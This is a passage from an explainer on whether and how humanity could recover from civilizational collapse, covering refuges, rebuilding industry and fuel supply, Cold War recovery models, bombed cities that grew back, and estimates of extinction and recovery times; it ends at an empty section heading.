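Some countries might escape the worst of all three kinds of damage. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, looked for island nations that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter and then compared how resilient they were in other ways. In 2022 they reported that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu seemed most likely to cope. Xia's team also found that Australia and New Zealand would suffer less than other countries, partly because wheat would still grow in Australia.

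These countries would need more than food to keep working. Boyd and Wilson warned that New Zealand could break down quickly without trade, because it makes few of the spare parts it needs and its energy supply is fragile. It gets most of its electricity from renewable sources, mostly dams, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports its gasoline and diesel. It could grow more than enough food and still be unable to harvest it or take it to the cities. Many refugees might also arrive, especially in Australia.

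Some of these weaknesses would be fairly cheap to fix. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a 2025 case study of a medium-sized New Zealand city, found that gardens and parks could feed only about a fifth of the city's people if fuel imports stopped. Feeding the rest would require nearby fields, some of them planted with fuel crops. The study recommends routinely growing suitable crops there before any disaster, because new farmland is slow and expensive to prepare.

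The philosopher Karim Jebari proposed a more extreme precaution, underground refuges that would be isolated and self-sufficient. People would have to live in them all the time, because an unforeseen disaster might give no warning. He compared the refuges to the safety barriers that engineers add to a machine in case it fails in a way nobody predicted.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that such refuges would probably add little. A refuge makes a decisive difference only if a disaster kills everyone outside it, spares the people inside, and leaves a world they can rebuild. Most disasters would either leave many other survivors or be severe enough to destroy the refuge too. The world also already has partial refuges, including government bunkers, submarines, remote islands and peoples who avoid outside contact.

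Beckstead's argument is convincing for nuclear winter, in which millions of Australians and New Zealanders would probably still be alive after any bunker's food ran out. The argument is weaker for an engineered disease that spread unnoticed for months, since the disease could reach every island with an airport before anyone closed the borders. People already living in strict isolation might then be among the few survivors. A refuge of 100 or 200 people would barely meet the short-term genetic goals and would lack most trades, so it would need farmers and mechanics as well as good air filters. But once the disease had died out, the refuge's residents could use whatever tools, seed and preserved food remained in the empty towns nearby.

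## What it would take to rebuild industry

After a collapse, survivors could use salvaged tools for years before they had to make new ones. Making them requires trades that depend on one another, since nobody can build a lathe without steel, or make much steel without a furnace that withstands the heat. Dartnell's *The Knowledge* explains how a small society could relearn these trades. Rodriguez summarized the book's main steps in a draft written under Dartnell's supervision, though she warns that parts of it may be substantially wrong.

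### The order of the steps

Industry requires a farm surplus because others must grow food for the people who smelt metal and make tools. Rodriguez estimates that one farm worker using crop rotation, manure, wood ash, crushed bones and simple machines such as seed drills could free five others for different work. In a region of a million people, half of whom work, 125,000 could do other jobs if three-quarters of the workers farmed, as in most earlier societies. If only a sixth farmed, about 417,000 could. Better farming could therefore help industry as much as tripling the population. Hoes and scythes last for decades, and smiths could forge more from scrap. Rodriguez thinks survivors could also keep some vehicles running for decades on alcohol or wood gas, but tires would be a problem because natural rubber comes from the tropics.

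Survivors would next need heat. They could make charcoal by baking wood with little or no air, and with bellows the charcoal would burn hot enough to work iron. If they baked the wood in a sealed container and cooled the fumes, they would also collect methanol, acetone, acetic acid and pitch. They could build a first kiln from ordinary clay bricks, then use it to fire better bricks for a hotter kiln.

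Survivors could use scrap steel for a long time before the good scrap ran out and they had to smelt ore, the hardest part of ironmaking. The world's buildings, vehicles, rails and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel. Britain made about 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850, and 1% of the world's steel would equal about 130 years of production at that rate. A smith can reshape scrap at about 1,100°C, but casting steel takes about 1,500°C. Unpainted steel outdoors loses a few hundredths of a millimeter a year from each face, so a car door might rust through within decades, while a railway rail could last for centuries.

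Lime is easier to make. Roasting limestone, chalk or seashells at about 900°C produces quicklime, and adding water turns it into slaked lime, which can be used to make mortar, treat sewage and improve poor soils. Salvaged bags of cement would be useless within a few years, because cement hardens as it absorbs moisture. But Rodriguez expects reinforced concrete buildings to stand for several hundred years, so survivors could shelter in them before they had new mortar.

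Survivors could get alkalis for soap, glass and paper from the ash of wood and seaweed, but acids are harder to make. Sulfuric acid is used in fertilizer, batteries, detergents and explosives, and people have already mined most of the easily reached sulfur around volcanoes. Survivors could roast pyrite, or fool's gold, to release sulfur dioxide, then react this gas with chlorine over charcoal as a step toward making the acid. Making chlorine usually requires passing electricity through salt water, so they would need a generator first. Manufacturers in the 18th century made sulfuric acid without electricity, using saltpeter and lead-lined chambers. Salvaging acid would help little, since all the world's car batteries together hold only about 1% of what industry makes in a year.

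Machine tools shape rough metal into parts that fit together. On a lathe, a long screw moves the cutting tool steadily along the rotating metal, so a lathe with an accurate screw can cut many more. Rodriguez notes that the first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, and advises survivors to look for one in the ruins. They would have a good chance of finding one, because many century-old lathes still work. They could also build a workshop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, as the American machinist David Gingery showed in the 1980s.

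Survivors with wire, magnets and a lathe could generate electricity. People in the Bosnian War made floating generators from car alternators and other scavenged parts. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with the 90,000 that Rodriguez gives for one American's total annual energy use. That American's use averages about 10 kilowatts, equal to the work of 14 horses without rest. Salvaged solar panels would still produce useful power after 25 or 30 years, though the electronics that connect them to ordinary appliances often fail sooner.

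Semiconductors would be the last industry to rebuild. An advanced chip factory costs more than $20 billion, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Simple chips are far easier to make. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made some in his parents' garage, although he had secondhand equipment and could buy pure silicon and chemicals. Salvaged computers might run for a decade or two, and longer if someone could replace their failing capacitors. A society with steel, engines, radios and active scientists would count as recovered long before it could make a modern processor.

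### Whether enough fuel is left

Coal powered most of the first industrial revolution, and British miners dug it with picks and shovels from seams near the surface. The first commercial oil well in the United States struck oil in 1859, only 21 meters down. People have since used up most deposits this easy to reach.

In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Dartnell asked whether a society could industrialize again without fossil fuels. In a passage that a blog reposted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he noted that the earliest steam engines turned less than 1% of their fuel's energy into useful work, and that people could afford to run them because coal at the mine was almost free. He doubted that people without easily accessible coal would test such inefficient prototypes, or that they could build an internal combustion engine without first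 learning from steam engines.

Producing high temperatures is a second difficulty. In the passage quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell explains that mirrors can concentrate sunlight to make steam but can't easily heat a blast furnace. This leaves "few good options but to burn stuff", though he adds that the fuel need not be fossil. The philosopher MacAskill (2022) took the essay to mean that rebuilding industry without fossil fuels would be difficult.

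Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains to rebuild industry. Her example is North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Its coal gives about a quarter less heat per ton than typical British coal, so it produced about one and a half times as much energy as Britain's 1850 output. Worldwide reserves are about a trillion tonnes, while Britain mined about 2 billion tonnes between 1750 and 1850.

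These totals make the coal look more accessible than it would be. A reserve is coal that companies can mine profitably with today's machines. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* found that older energy projections assumed far more coal than modern estimates consider recoverable. At the Wyoming mine, giant diggers and trucks strip away tens of meters of rock and soil. Survivors would find some coal already exposed, but it might have flooded or burned. Without working trains, they would also struggle to move it out of a thinly populated area.

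Still, a smaller population needs less coal. In 1850 Britain mined about 2.4 tons per person, and only about 1% of its people were miners. At the same rate, 80 million survivors would need about 190 million tons a year, the output of two mines the size of North Antelope Rochelle. A region of a million people would need about 10,000 miners and one good seam.

Wood could replace much of this coal. If a hectare of managed woodland grows 4 tonnes of dry wood a year, it provides about as much heat as 2.7 tonnes of coal. Britain would have needed about 19 million hectares of woodland to replace the coal it used in 1850, roughly four-fifths of the country. For 80 million survivors, replacing the same amount of coal per person would take about 70 million hectares, less than 2% of the world's 4 billion hectares of forest. Making charcoal wastes around half of the wood's energy, so they would need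 about twice as much land if they turned all the wood into charcoal. Land would still be plentiful, but people would have to fell the trees, then dry and haul the bulky wood.

Brazil and Sweden show that charcoal can support real industry. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) presents Brazil as the answer in Dartnell's essay. Brazilian ironworks use charcoal, much of it from eucalyptus plantations, to make several million tonnes of iron a year, more than Britain made in 1850. Sweden made about half a million tonnes in 1900, nearly all with charcoal. But both countries could buy other fuels abroad, and Sweden imported British coal for its engines.

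Water could supply much of the motion and some of the heat that industry needs. As late as about 1830, water wheels provided roughly as much power to British industry as steam engines did. Today's hydroelectric dams generate about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. If dams producing a tenth of that survived, 80 million people would have about 5,500 kilowatt-hours each a year, more than the present world average from all sources. They could use it to melt scrap and make chlorine or fertilizer. Most of them would have to live near a working dam, because long power lines need transformers that would be hard to replace.

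These quantities suggest that fuel shortages would slow a first recovery but not prevent it. Dartnell's point about prototypes is weaker for people who know how an efficient engine works, though they would still have to bore its cylinders accurately. His argument is much stronger if the survivors are too scattered to reach a forest, a dam or a coal seam, or if the collapse comes after another century of heavy mining. Rodriguez also doubts that resources would last through many collapses. Climate policy would help, since limiting warming to 1.5°C would leave about nine-tenths of known coal reserves in the ground.

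### What Cold War planners expected

US planners spent decades studying how an economy might recover from nuclear attack. Hill (1987) reviewed this work for the Federal Emergency Management Agency in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*. Many of the studies used input-output models, which list what each industry needs to make its product. A ton of steel, for example, takes a certain amount of ore, coke and power. The modelers removed the factories and workers that would be lost in an attack, then calculated what the rest could produce.

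In 1958, Paul Clark of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made one of the earliest estimates of how economic output would recover after an attack. He assumed that the attack completely destroyed the 50 largest metropolitan areas, along with a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing. A year later, output would be 56% of its earlier level, or about as much per person as in 1929 or 1940. After ten years, it would reach 89% if survivors invested at a constant rate, and 128% if they held down consumption for the first five years. A 1973 study likewise projected that output would recover within a decade, even after the heaviest attack it covered.

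Much of this optimism came from the models' assumptions. In 1965 J. Wright and B. Smith compared two sets of recipes and found that the simulated economy stopped completely when every industry needed all its usual inputs, but could use nearly all its surviving capacity when industries could do without some of them. Hill also points out that the models assumed there would be money, property law and a working market. Two later models that tried to include management and morale gave less hopeful results. In one, surviving factories were not enough for recovery without good management. In the other, people's psychological reaction could prevent recovery once the damage passed a certain level.

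Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, asked when a damaged economy could support itself at all. As Hill explains, Winter's model finds the smallest stock of equipment, K*, that lets L workers produce enough to live on, replace what wears out and meet fixed public needs:

L·f(K*/L) = cL + dK* + R.

Here f is output per worker, which rises with equipment per worker; c is consumption per worker; d is the share of equipment that wears out each year; and R is the fixed public need. Survivors with less equipment than K* can still recover if they live on stored food while they build more, which Winter described as a race to rebuild before the stores ran out.

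Suppose that 100 workers each consume one unit a year, each unit of equipment produces a quarter of a unit a year, 5% of equipment wears out annually, and R is zero. K* is then 500 units. Workers who start with 400 units can reach 500 in about 15 months if they put all their output into new equipment. If they start with 200, they need five years. By the earlier estimates of food stores, if half of humanity had died, survivors could live on stored food for 15 months only under the most favorable assumptions. If 90% had died, they might last five years, but only with little spoilage and fair sharing. Winter warned that such a simple model would probably be too optimistic, because the surviving equipment might be the wrong kind or in the wrong place.

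In *Economic Recovery* (1965), Hirshleifer, another RAND economist, expected a period of hardship but thought history gave no reason for pessimism about eventual recovery. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, was more cautious in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). It expected conditions to get worse before they improved, as people used up supplies and machines wore out faster than industry could replace them. It added that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that industrial civilization would collapse in the areas attacked.

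In a chapter of *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduced by Atomic Archive, the US Office of Technology Assessment expected organization to be the most serious problem. People would not leave home to work if looters might take their belongings, or if nobody could pay them in money they trusted. Owners might hide their stocks to keep the government from confiscating them. If survivors failed to restore production before stocks ran out, the United States might return to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages.

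These studies are now old, and most predate the research on nuclear winter. Most also left out foreign trade, although many countries might have escaped the attack. A 1975 study raised the concern that factories were replacing air-powered controls with electronic ones, which are more vulnerable to nuclear attack and harder to make. Factories today depend far more on electronics.

### Bombed cities that grew back

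Japan offers evidence of recovery from bombing. In 2002 the economists Davis and Weinstein studied 303 Japanese cities, including 66 that the Allies had targeted heavily in the Second World War. The bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities and two-thirds of their productive capacity, and killed about 300,000 people.

Davis and Weinstein found that the Japanese cities that shrank most during the Second World War grew fastest afterwards. The typical bombed city regained its former share of Japan's population within about 15 years. After allowing for each city's prewar growth, full recovery took just under 20 years. Hiroshima, which lost more than a fifth of its people and two-thirds of its built-up area, took a little longer than most. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before the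 war.

This shows that cities are resilient when most of the country around them survives. About 80% of the cities in the sample were virtually untouched, and in those that had any casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population. Most of the people who disappeared from bombed cities had fled and could come back. The measure is also relative, so all the cities could have become much poorer without affecting the result.

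Government spending on rebuilding had only a small effect on which Japanese cities grew. However, Davis and Weinstein counted only money directed to particular places, and most food aid and industrial support went to the country as a whole. The United States gave Japan roughly $2 billion in aid during the occupation, and Japan could soon import fuel, food and machinery again, so the result doesn't show that Japan could have recovered alone.

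Germany's experience suggests that institutions matter too. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a study in which bombed West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, but East German ones did not. Both had lost buildings and people, but they had different economic systems after the war.

### How many people an industrial economy needs

Estimates of the minimum industrial population differ partly because they assume different levels of technology. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who estimated that maintaining everything we have now would take 100 million to one billion people. He got the upper figure by adding up the populations of the main industrial regions, and the lower one by listing specialities. He guessed that civil aviation alone might need half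 a million people. Even a field with only 500 experts must train about 20 a year, plus future trainers and replacements for those who drop out.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted Stross's question, guessed that a world of a billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer per person than those people are now. The economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2025), observed in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* that the rich countries of the OECD ran a nearly self-sufficient modern economy in the later 20th century, and that their combined population stayed below a billion until 1980. He also made a lower estimate of 600 million by taking the population of the United States, which he put at about 400 million, and adding 200 million for the foreign workers who supply its imports and the people who supply those workers. Both calculations estimate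 a sufficient population, so the minimum could be much lower.

Elon Musk has often said that a self-sufficient city on Mars would need about a million people. This is a judgment of how many people it would take to reproduce Earth's industries, not the result of a model. The labor model that gave 110 settlers includes only a few basic industries, which would be much easier to reproduce. OTA wrote that a few million people could sustain "a reasonably modern economy under favorable circumstances", but did not explain how it got this number.

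Stross's reasoning suggests a rough formula. If an economy needs S specialities with n people in each, and a share w of the population works in them, it needs Sn/w people. If that share is a tenth, 20,000 specialities of 500 people each require a population of 100 million, while 2,000 specialities of 50 people each require one million. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show how much the answer depends on numbers nobody has measured.

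1900-level technology would probably need far fewer people than advanced chips do. Sweden had about 5 million people in 1900 and made its own steel, telephones and electrical machinery. It also imported coal and foreign inventions, so a closed economy at the same level might need several times as many people. Survivors would save some labor by using scrap and old textbooks, but would lose those savings if bandits or broken bridges cut their towns off from one another. Advanced chips need a huge market as well as specialists, because a small number of buyers could not pay for the factories or keep thousands of suppliers in business.

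All these estimates for industry are much less well supported than the genetic thresholds. They range from a million people to a billion and rest mainly on judgment, and no isolated group has ever tested them. Researchers can check the genetic thresholds against animals and known founder groups, and the thresholds for the same goal usually differ by a factor of about two. If 1% of humanity survived, the 80 million survivors would fall just short of Stross's lower figure for keeping everything, but would far exceed OTA's few million. Their numbers would help only if enough of them could trade with one another.

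### Preparing beforehand

Some of the cheapest preparations protect things that survivors could not quickly recreate. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian Arctic island, holds more than a million backup seed samples from crop collections around the world. Researchers whose collection in Syria became unreachable during the civil war withdrew their samples in 2015 and grew new seed from them. A sample usually contains about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed produced 40 more at every harvest, four harvests would yield about 50 tonnes, enough to sow roughly 340 hectares. The vault could therefore restore a lost crop variety but not feed anyone soon. Survivors without ships could not reach it, so smaller seed banks in many countries would be more useful to them.

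Knowledge is already widely dispersed. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, some 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books kept in a dry climate could last for centuries. Digital archives hold far more but need working computers, and many storage devices lose data after some years without power.

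After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's librarian, Keyes Metcalf, how to preserve a record of civilization. Metcalf drew up a rough plan to microfilm 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages, and bury about ten copies in different places. They dropped the idea because news of it might cause panic and because libraries in university towns would probably survive. Metcalf later helped build up large collections at universities in the southern hemisphere.

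A library of that size would be hard to use without a guide, which is why recovery manuals such as *The Knowledge* would be useful. A manual can put the steps in order and warn readers about methods that don't work, but readers would still need practice. Publishers could test a manual cheaply by asking beginners to make lime, charcoal or a simple generator from its instructions, then rewriting the pages where they fail.

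Protecting equipment costs more. Clark's 1958 study recommended stockpiling building materials, keeping normal stocks of metals and machinery, and sheltering complete factories that make durable goods. Ten years later, another researcher calculated that investing $295 million in key industries could allow the damaged US economy to support 200 million survivors instead of 151 million. A modern stockpile might include large transformers, machine tools and precision screws, stored away from likely targets.

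Another proposal is to leave easily reached coal in the ground. *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* discusses buying mines and closing them, which would also reduce carbon emissions, but cites researcher John Halstead's finding that this would be extremely expensive. Some coal leases cost only a few million dollars, but the buyer must produce coal and share the revenue with the owner. On US federal land, production must begin within ten years. Governments could change such rules far more easily than a private buyer could work around them.

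## Estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent stagnation after collapse

Few researchers have estimated how likely different outcomes would be after a collapse. The most detailed attempt is Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). It estimates how likely the survivors would be to die out within about a generation as a direct result of the first catastrophe. The estimates exclude later disasters, centuries of stagnation that end in extinction, and a recovery that leads to permanent tyranny.

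### Three levels of loss

Rodriguez considered three catastrophes of increasing severity. The last column gives her verdicts in her own words.

| Share of people killed | Survivors at first | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | "very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | "fairly unlikely" |

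If civilization did collapse after half of humanity died, Rodriguez expects fighting over the leftover supplies would leave about 10 to 100 million survivors. She cites estimates that Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, or possibly as many as 3 billion subsistence farmers on a mostly vegetarian diet.

In the 90% case, Rodriguez expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and violence. Farming would still be possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, and fallout would miss large areas. A 1983 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. Rodriguez puts the US and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which would proportionally contaminate up to 7.5% of the hemisphere's land. She worries more about a second nuclear attack if all the survivors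 crowded into one region, such as Australia.

In the 99.99% case, she expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades. She is mainly unsure whether these shocks would be worse than she assumes, and whether groups would avoid one another for fear of infection until each became too small to survive. She thinks the extra dangers raise the chance of extinction by only 10–20% over the 90% case. At one point in her discussion she calls extinction "fairly likely" here, but this seems to be a slip, since she says the opposite in both her summary and her final verdict.

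Rodriguez says these judgments rest on little research. She spent about an hour on whether scattered survivors would find each other and about another hour on natural shocks, so the judgments are best read as one careful person's first impressions.

### Why 8,000 survivors might be too few

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. That threshold is at least eight times her estimate of the genetic minimum, which is 100 to 1,000 people, and perhaps hundreds of times.

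A genetic minimum applies to a group that already lives together and can feed itself, whereas the turning point includes everyone alive just after the catastrophe, even people who will soon starve, are past childbearing age or have nobody else nearby.

Distance could make it hard for groups of survivors to find each other. If 800,000 survivors lived in groups of ten spread evenly over the world's land, Rodriguez calculates that a group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to find another. For groups of 100, the area would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. If only 8,000 people survived, in groups of 100, it would be about the size of Libya. Real survivors would gather near rivers, roads and abandoned cities, so they would meet sooner than if they were spread evenly. But oceans would separate some groups, and others would not want to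 meet.

The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, reached a similar view in a different way. He assumed that 100 people living close together could save humanity, since groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. If the survivors were scattered and could not travel, he thought it might take many thousands. In his main example, only one in 50 people who survive the disaster also survive the social collapse that follows. At that rate, 5,000 people would have to survive the disaster for 100 to survive the collapse, which is not far below Rodriguez's range. Hanson describes the curve behind the one-in-50 figure as speculative, so this rough agreement is weak evidence.

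### When every group has to fail

Rodriguez also calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If survivors live in n separate groups and each group dies out independently with probability p, the chance that all die out is p^n. The table applies this formula to her 800,000 survivors. Its last column adds a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group.

| Groups | People in each | All fail if p is 99% | All fail if p is 90% | p is 90%, with a 5% shared cause |
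|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 0.03% | almost 0 | 5% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 45% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 92% | 43% | 46% |

Even if each of 800 groups has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is about one in 3,000. That chance rises to 45% with 80 groups and 92% with eight, but those groups are larger and should be harder to wipe out. Rodriguez would put the chance of dying out at no more than 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. At those upper limits, the chance of extinction is about one in 5,000 for 80 groups of 10,000 and 17% for eight groups of 100,000.

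The same formula shows how pessimistic her turning point is. If survivors live in isolated groups of 1,000, there would be 80 groups at the upper end of her range and eight at the lower end. For extinction to have a 50% chance, each group would need a 99.1% chance of dying out if there were 80 groups, or a 91.7% chance if there were eight. If such groups are usually less likely to die out than that, and their fates are independent, the turning point should be lower.

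The calculation's weakest assumption is that groups survive or die out independently. If a disease or loss of sunlight has probability c of killing every group, the chance of extinction becomes c + (1 − c)p^n, where p is each group's chance of dying out from other causes and n is the number of groups. Adding groups can never bring this below c. With c at 5%, 800 groups have about the same chance of all dying out as 8,000. Rodriguez acknowledges that her estimates would be too optimistic if groups faced shared causes of failure, such as nuclear winter, large regional disasters, or shock and distrust that could affect survivors everywhere.

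Not knowing p has a similar effect. Suppose there are 800 groups, and p is equally likely to be 99% or 99.99%. Putting the average, about 99.5%, into the formula gives a 1.7% chance of extinction. But the true chance is about 46%, because if the higher figure were right, there would be a 92% chance of every group failing. We know so little about how a modern village would fare after a collapse that the estimate depends mostly on how much probability we give to the highest values of p. The calculation is still useful because it shows that, without a shared cause, extinction is likely only if almost every group can be expected to fail.

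### Extrapolating from past disasters

Hanson estimated the chance of extinction from the sizes of past disasters. For several kinds of disaster, the yearly chance of an event with severity S above some level s seems to follow a power law:

P(S > s) = k·s^(−α).

The lower α is, the more common very large events are compared with small ones. For deaths in war, Hanson used α = 0.41. Wars twice as deadly are then only about 25% less frequent, so together they cause about 50% more expected deaths. If the pattern continued, most expected deaths would come from wars that killed a large share of humanity.

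No past war has come close to that, so Hanson had to guess what happens at the end of the curve. If everyone is equally vulnerable, any war severe enough to kill as many people as there are in the world kills everybody. The yearly chance of this is about one in 1,000, or almost 10% a century. He preferred to illustrate a second possibility, in which some people are much harder to kill because they are remote, healthy or well supplied. Deaths D then depend on severity S and total population T:

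1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

A war with a severity of ten times the world's population would kill ten people in every 11. The chance of a war that leaves fewer than 100 people is one in 500,000 a year, or about one in 5,000 a century. The two guesses about human vulnerability therefore give results that differ by a factor of 500. Hanson called his analysis very crude and noted that researchers disagree about whether power laws fit such disasters.

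In the second version of his formula, the chance of ending up with fewer than a given number of survivors is proportional to that number raised to the power α. If humanity needed 1,000 survivors instead of 100, extinction would be only about 2.6 times as likely. An error in estimating the genetic minimum would matter much less than an error in estimating how many people live in places that escape the worst damage.

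### Forecasts for this century

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and unrecovered collapse, over the next hundred years. He put the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. He thought people would probably re-establish civilization after a collapse, partly because isolated peoples have founded civilizations independently at least seven times.

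Ord's figure for nuclear war combines the chance of a war with the chance that humanity never recovers from it. For example, if a full-scale war had a 5% chance of happening this century, his estimate of one in 1,000 would imply a 2% chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thought both war and recovery were less likely could arrive at the same figure.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill likewise judged that civilization would very probably recover even if 99% of people died, though he worried about the loss of easily reached coal. His judgment is not independent support for Rodriguez's, because he advised her on her project. Her work on stagnation also drew heavily on research and conversations with Dartnell and Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risk, so the agreement among these writers partly reflects shared research.

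A larger group of forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. They included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The organizers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

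Their answers on nuclear war suggest what they expected to happen to the survivors. Specialists gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.55% chance that they would cause extinction. Superforecasters gave 4% and 0.07%. Dividing each group's second figure by its first suggests that specialists saw about a 7% chance that a war of that size would cause extinction, and superforecasters about 2%. These estimates are rough, because the medians on the two questions may come from different people.

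The tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 people makes the question easier to settle but does not match any biological limit. Four thousand people in one fertile valley would count as extinct, though their number would far exceed what the short-term genetic goals require. If Rodriguez is right, 4,000 people scattered across the world would probably die out. The extinction question also left out a collapse in which millions of farmers survive but civilization never recovers.

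### How long it might take to industrialize again

Rodriguez wrote a draft on permanent stagnation in 2019 and 2020 and posted it in 2022. She considered a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both farming and industry and live by hunting and gathering. Since farming began in several places once the climate became warm and stable, she expected people to start farming again fairly quickly. She found it harder to judge whether they would industrialize again, because the industrial revolution began only once.

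Economic historians disagree about how lucky the Industrial Revolution was. Some think a growing market was enough, and that Rome or Song dynasty China could therefore have industrialized. China's registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101, and the country had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the 13th century. Others think industry also needed plentiful natural resources, or a rare combination of resources, high wages, and institutions and culture that rewarded invention.

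Rodriguez represented this disagreement with two sets of imaginary histories. In each set, a farming society's chance of industrializing is the same every year. In the first, industrialization takes 10,000 years on average, roughly as long as it really took, and 90% of the times fall between 500 and 30,000 years. The second assumes that Britain was very lucky to industrialize as early as it did, so the average is 90,000 years and the 90% range is 4,400 to 280,000 years.

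She then estimated how much survivors would gain or lose compared with the first farmers:

- Leftover equipment and depleted resources together would multiply the speed of progress by 0.5 to 1.5.
- Books and remembered knowledge would multiply it by 1.1 to 2.
- A faster-growing population would multiply it by 1.1 to 3.
- Surviving institutions, norms and values would multiply it by 5 to 10.
- Hostility to technology would multiply it by 0.9 to 1.

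Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original industrialization. Her ranges are 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. But these ranges imply that recovery is only about 4 to 9 times as fast. If it were 3 times as fast, which her factors allow, the pessimistic range would extend to about 93,000 years.

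Rodriguez's largest factor, her estimate for institutions and values, is also the most doubtful. She called it very speculative, and without it the total would range from 0.5 to 9, so survivors might take longer than their ancestors did. Books and scientific habits could still help enormously, but only if people kept using them through generations of hunger and insecurity.

### The odds of lasting long enough

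Rodriguez used recovery times to estimate the chance that humanity would survive natural dangers, such as asteroids and large eruptions, while it rebuilt. She used a natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 per year, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall had calculated in 2019 as a likely upper limit, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. At that rate, the chance of surviving t years is about e^(−t/870,000).

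This gives 99.99% for a recovery that takes 100 years and 96.3% for one that takes 33,000 years, just below her range of 97% to 99.99%. But the result depends heavily on the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculated a much looser limit of one in 14,000 a year, using only the 200,000 years that our species has certainly existed. At that rate, the chance of lasting 33,000 years would be about 9%, although Rodriguez's table gives 32%.

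These are the odds of avoiding natural extinction during the wait, assuming that any group that survives long enough will recover. They leave out new wars, human-caused pandemics, and permanent obstacles to recovery. The extinction rate is also based on populations spread across large parts of the world. A few thousand survivors in one region would be easier to wipe out, at least until they multiplied and spread.

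One commenter on the draft suggested that expensive fuel and minerals could keep survivors as poor farmers for as long as the scarcity lasted, rather than just delay industry. In a farming society, extra food tends to increase the population until the surplus is eaten. Living standards rise permanently only if output grows faster than population, and scarce resources could prevent that. Another commenter thought survivors could rebuild in about 200 years, even from hunter-gatherer life, because they would know from the start that aircraft and cannons were possible and would want them. These arguments are hard to reconcile by averaging because the first concerns whether people would have the resources to use inventions, while the second concerns how fast they would invent them.

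When Rodriguez posted the draft, she warned that she had become less optimistic, mainly because climate change could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. By her formula, a wait of 200,000 years would reduce the chance of surviving natural dangers to about 79%.

In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez said she had expected recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most. She said she could be wrong if a civilization kept recovering and destroying itself until its resources or luck ran out. Even with a 95% chance of recovering each time, it would have only a 60% chance of recovering from ten collapses in a row.

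The speed of past development suggests a longer time than she gave in the interview. A 2011 review by Melinda Zeder found that people in the Near East took about 2,000 years to go from their first attempts at farming to established agriculture. In 2024 Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer compared 23 regions and found that complex preindustrial societies typically took about 2,500 years to develop. Industrialization took roughly another 500 years, counting from around 1500, when the share of people working on the land began to fall in some European countries. Together the three stages took about 5,000 years.

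Survivors who kept farming would skip the first stage, and good records could shorten the others. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could copy and buy technology from countries that had already industrialized. The 5,000-year total leaves out the time before each change began, and survivors might have to wait for a climate that suited farming.

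### How long the population might take to regrow

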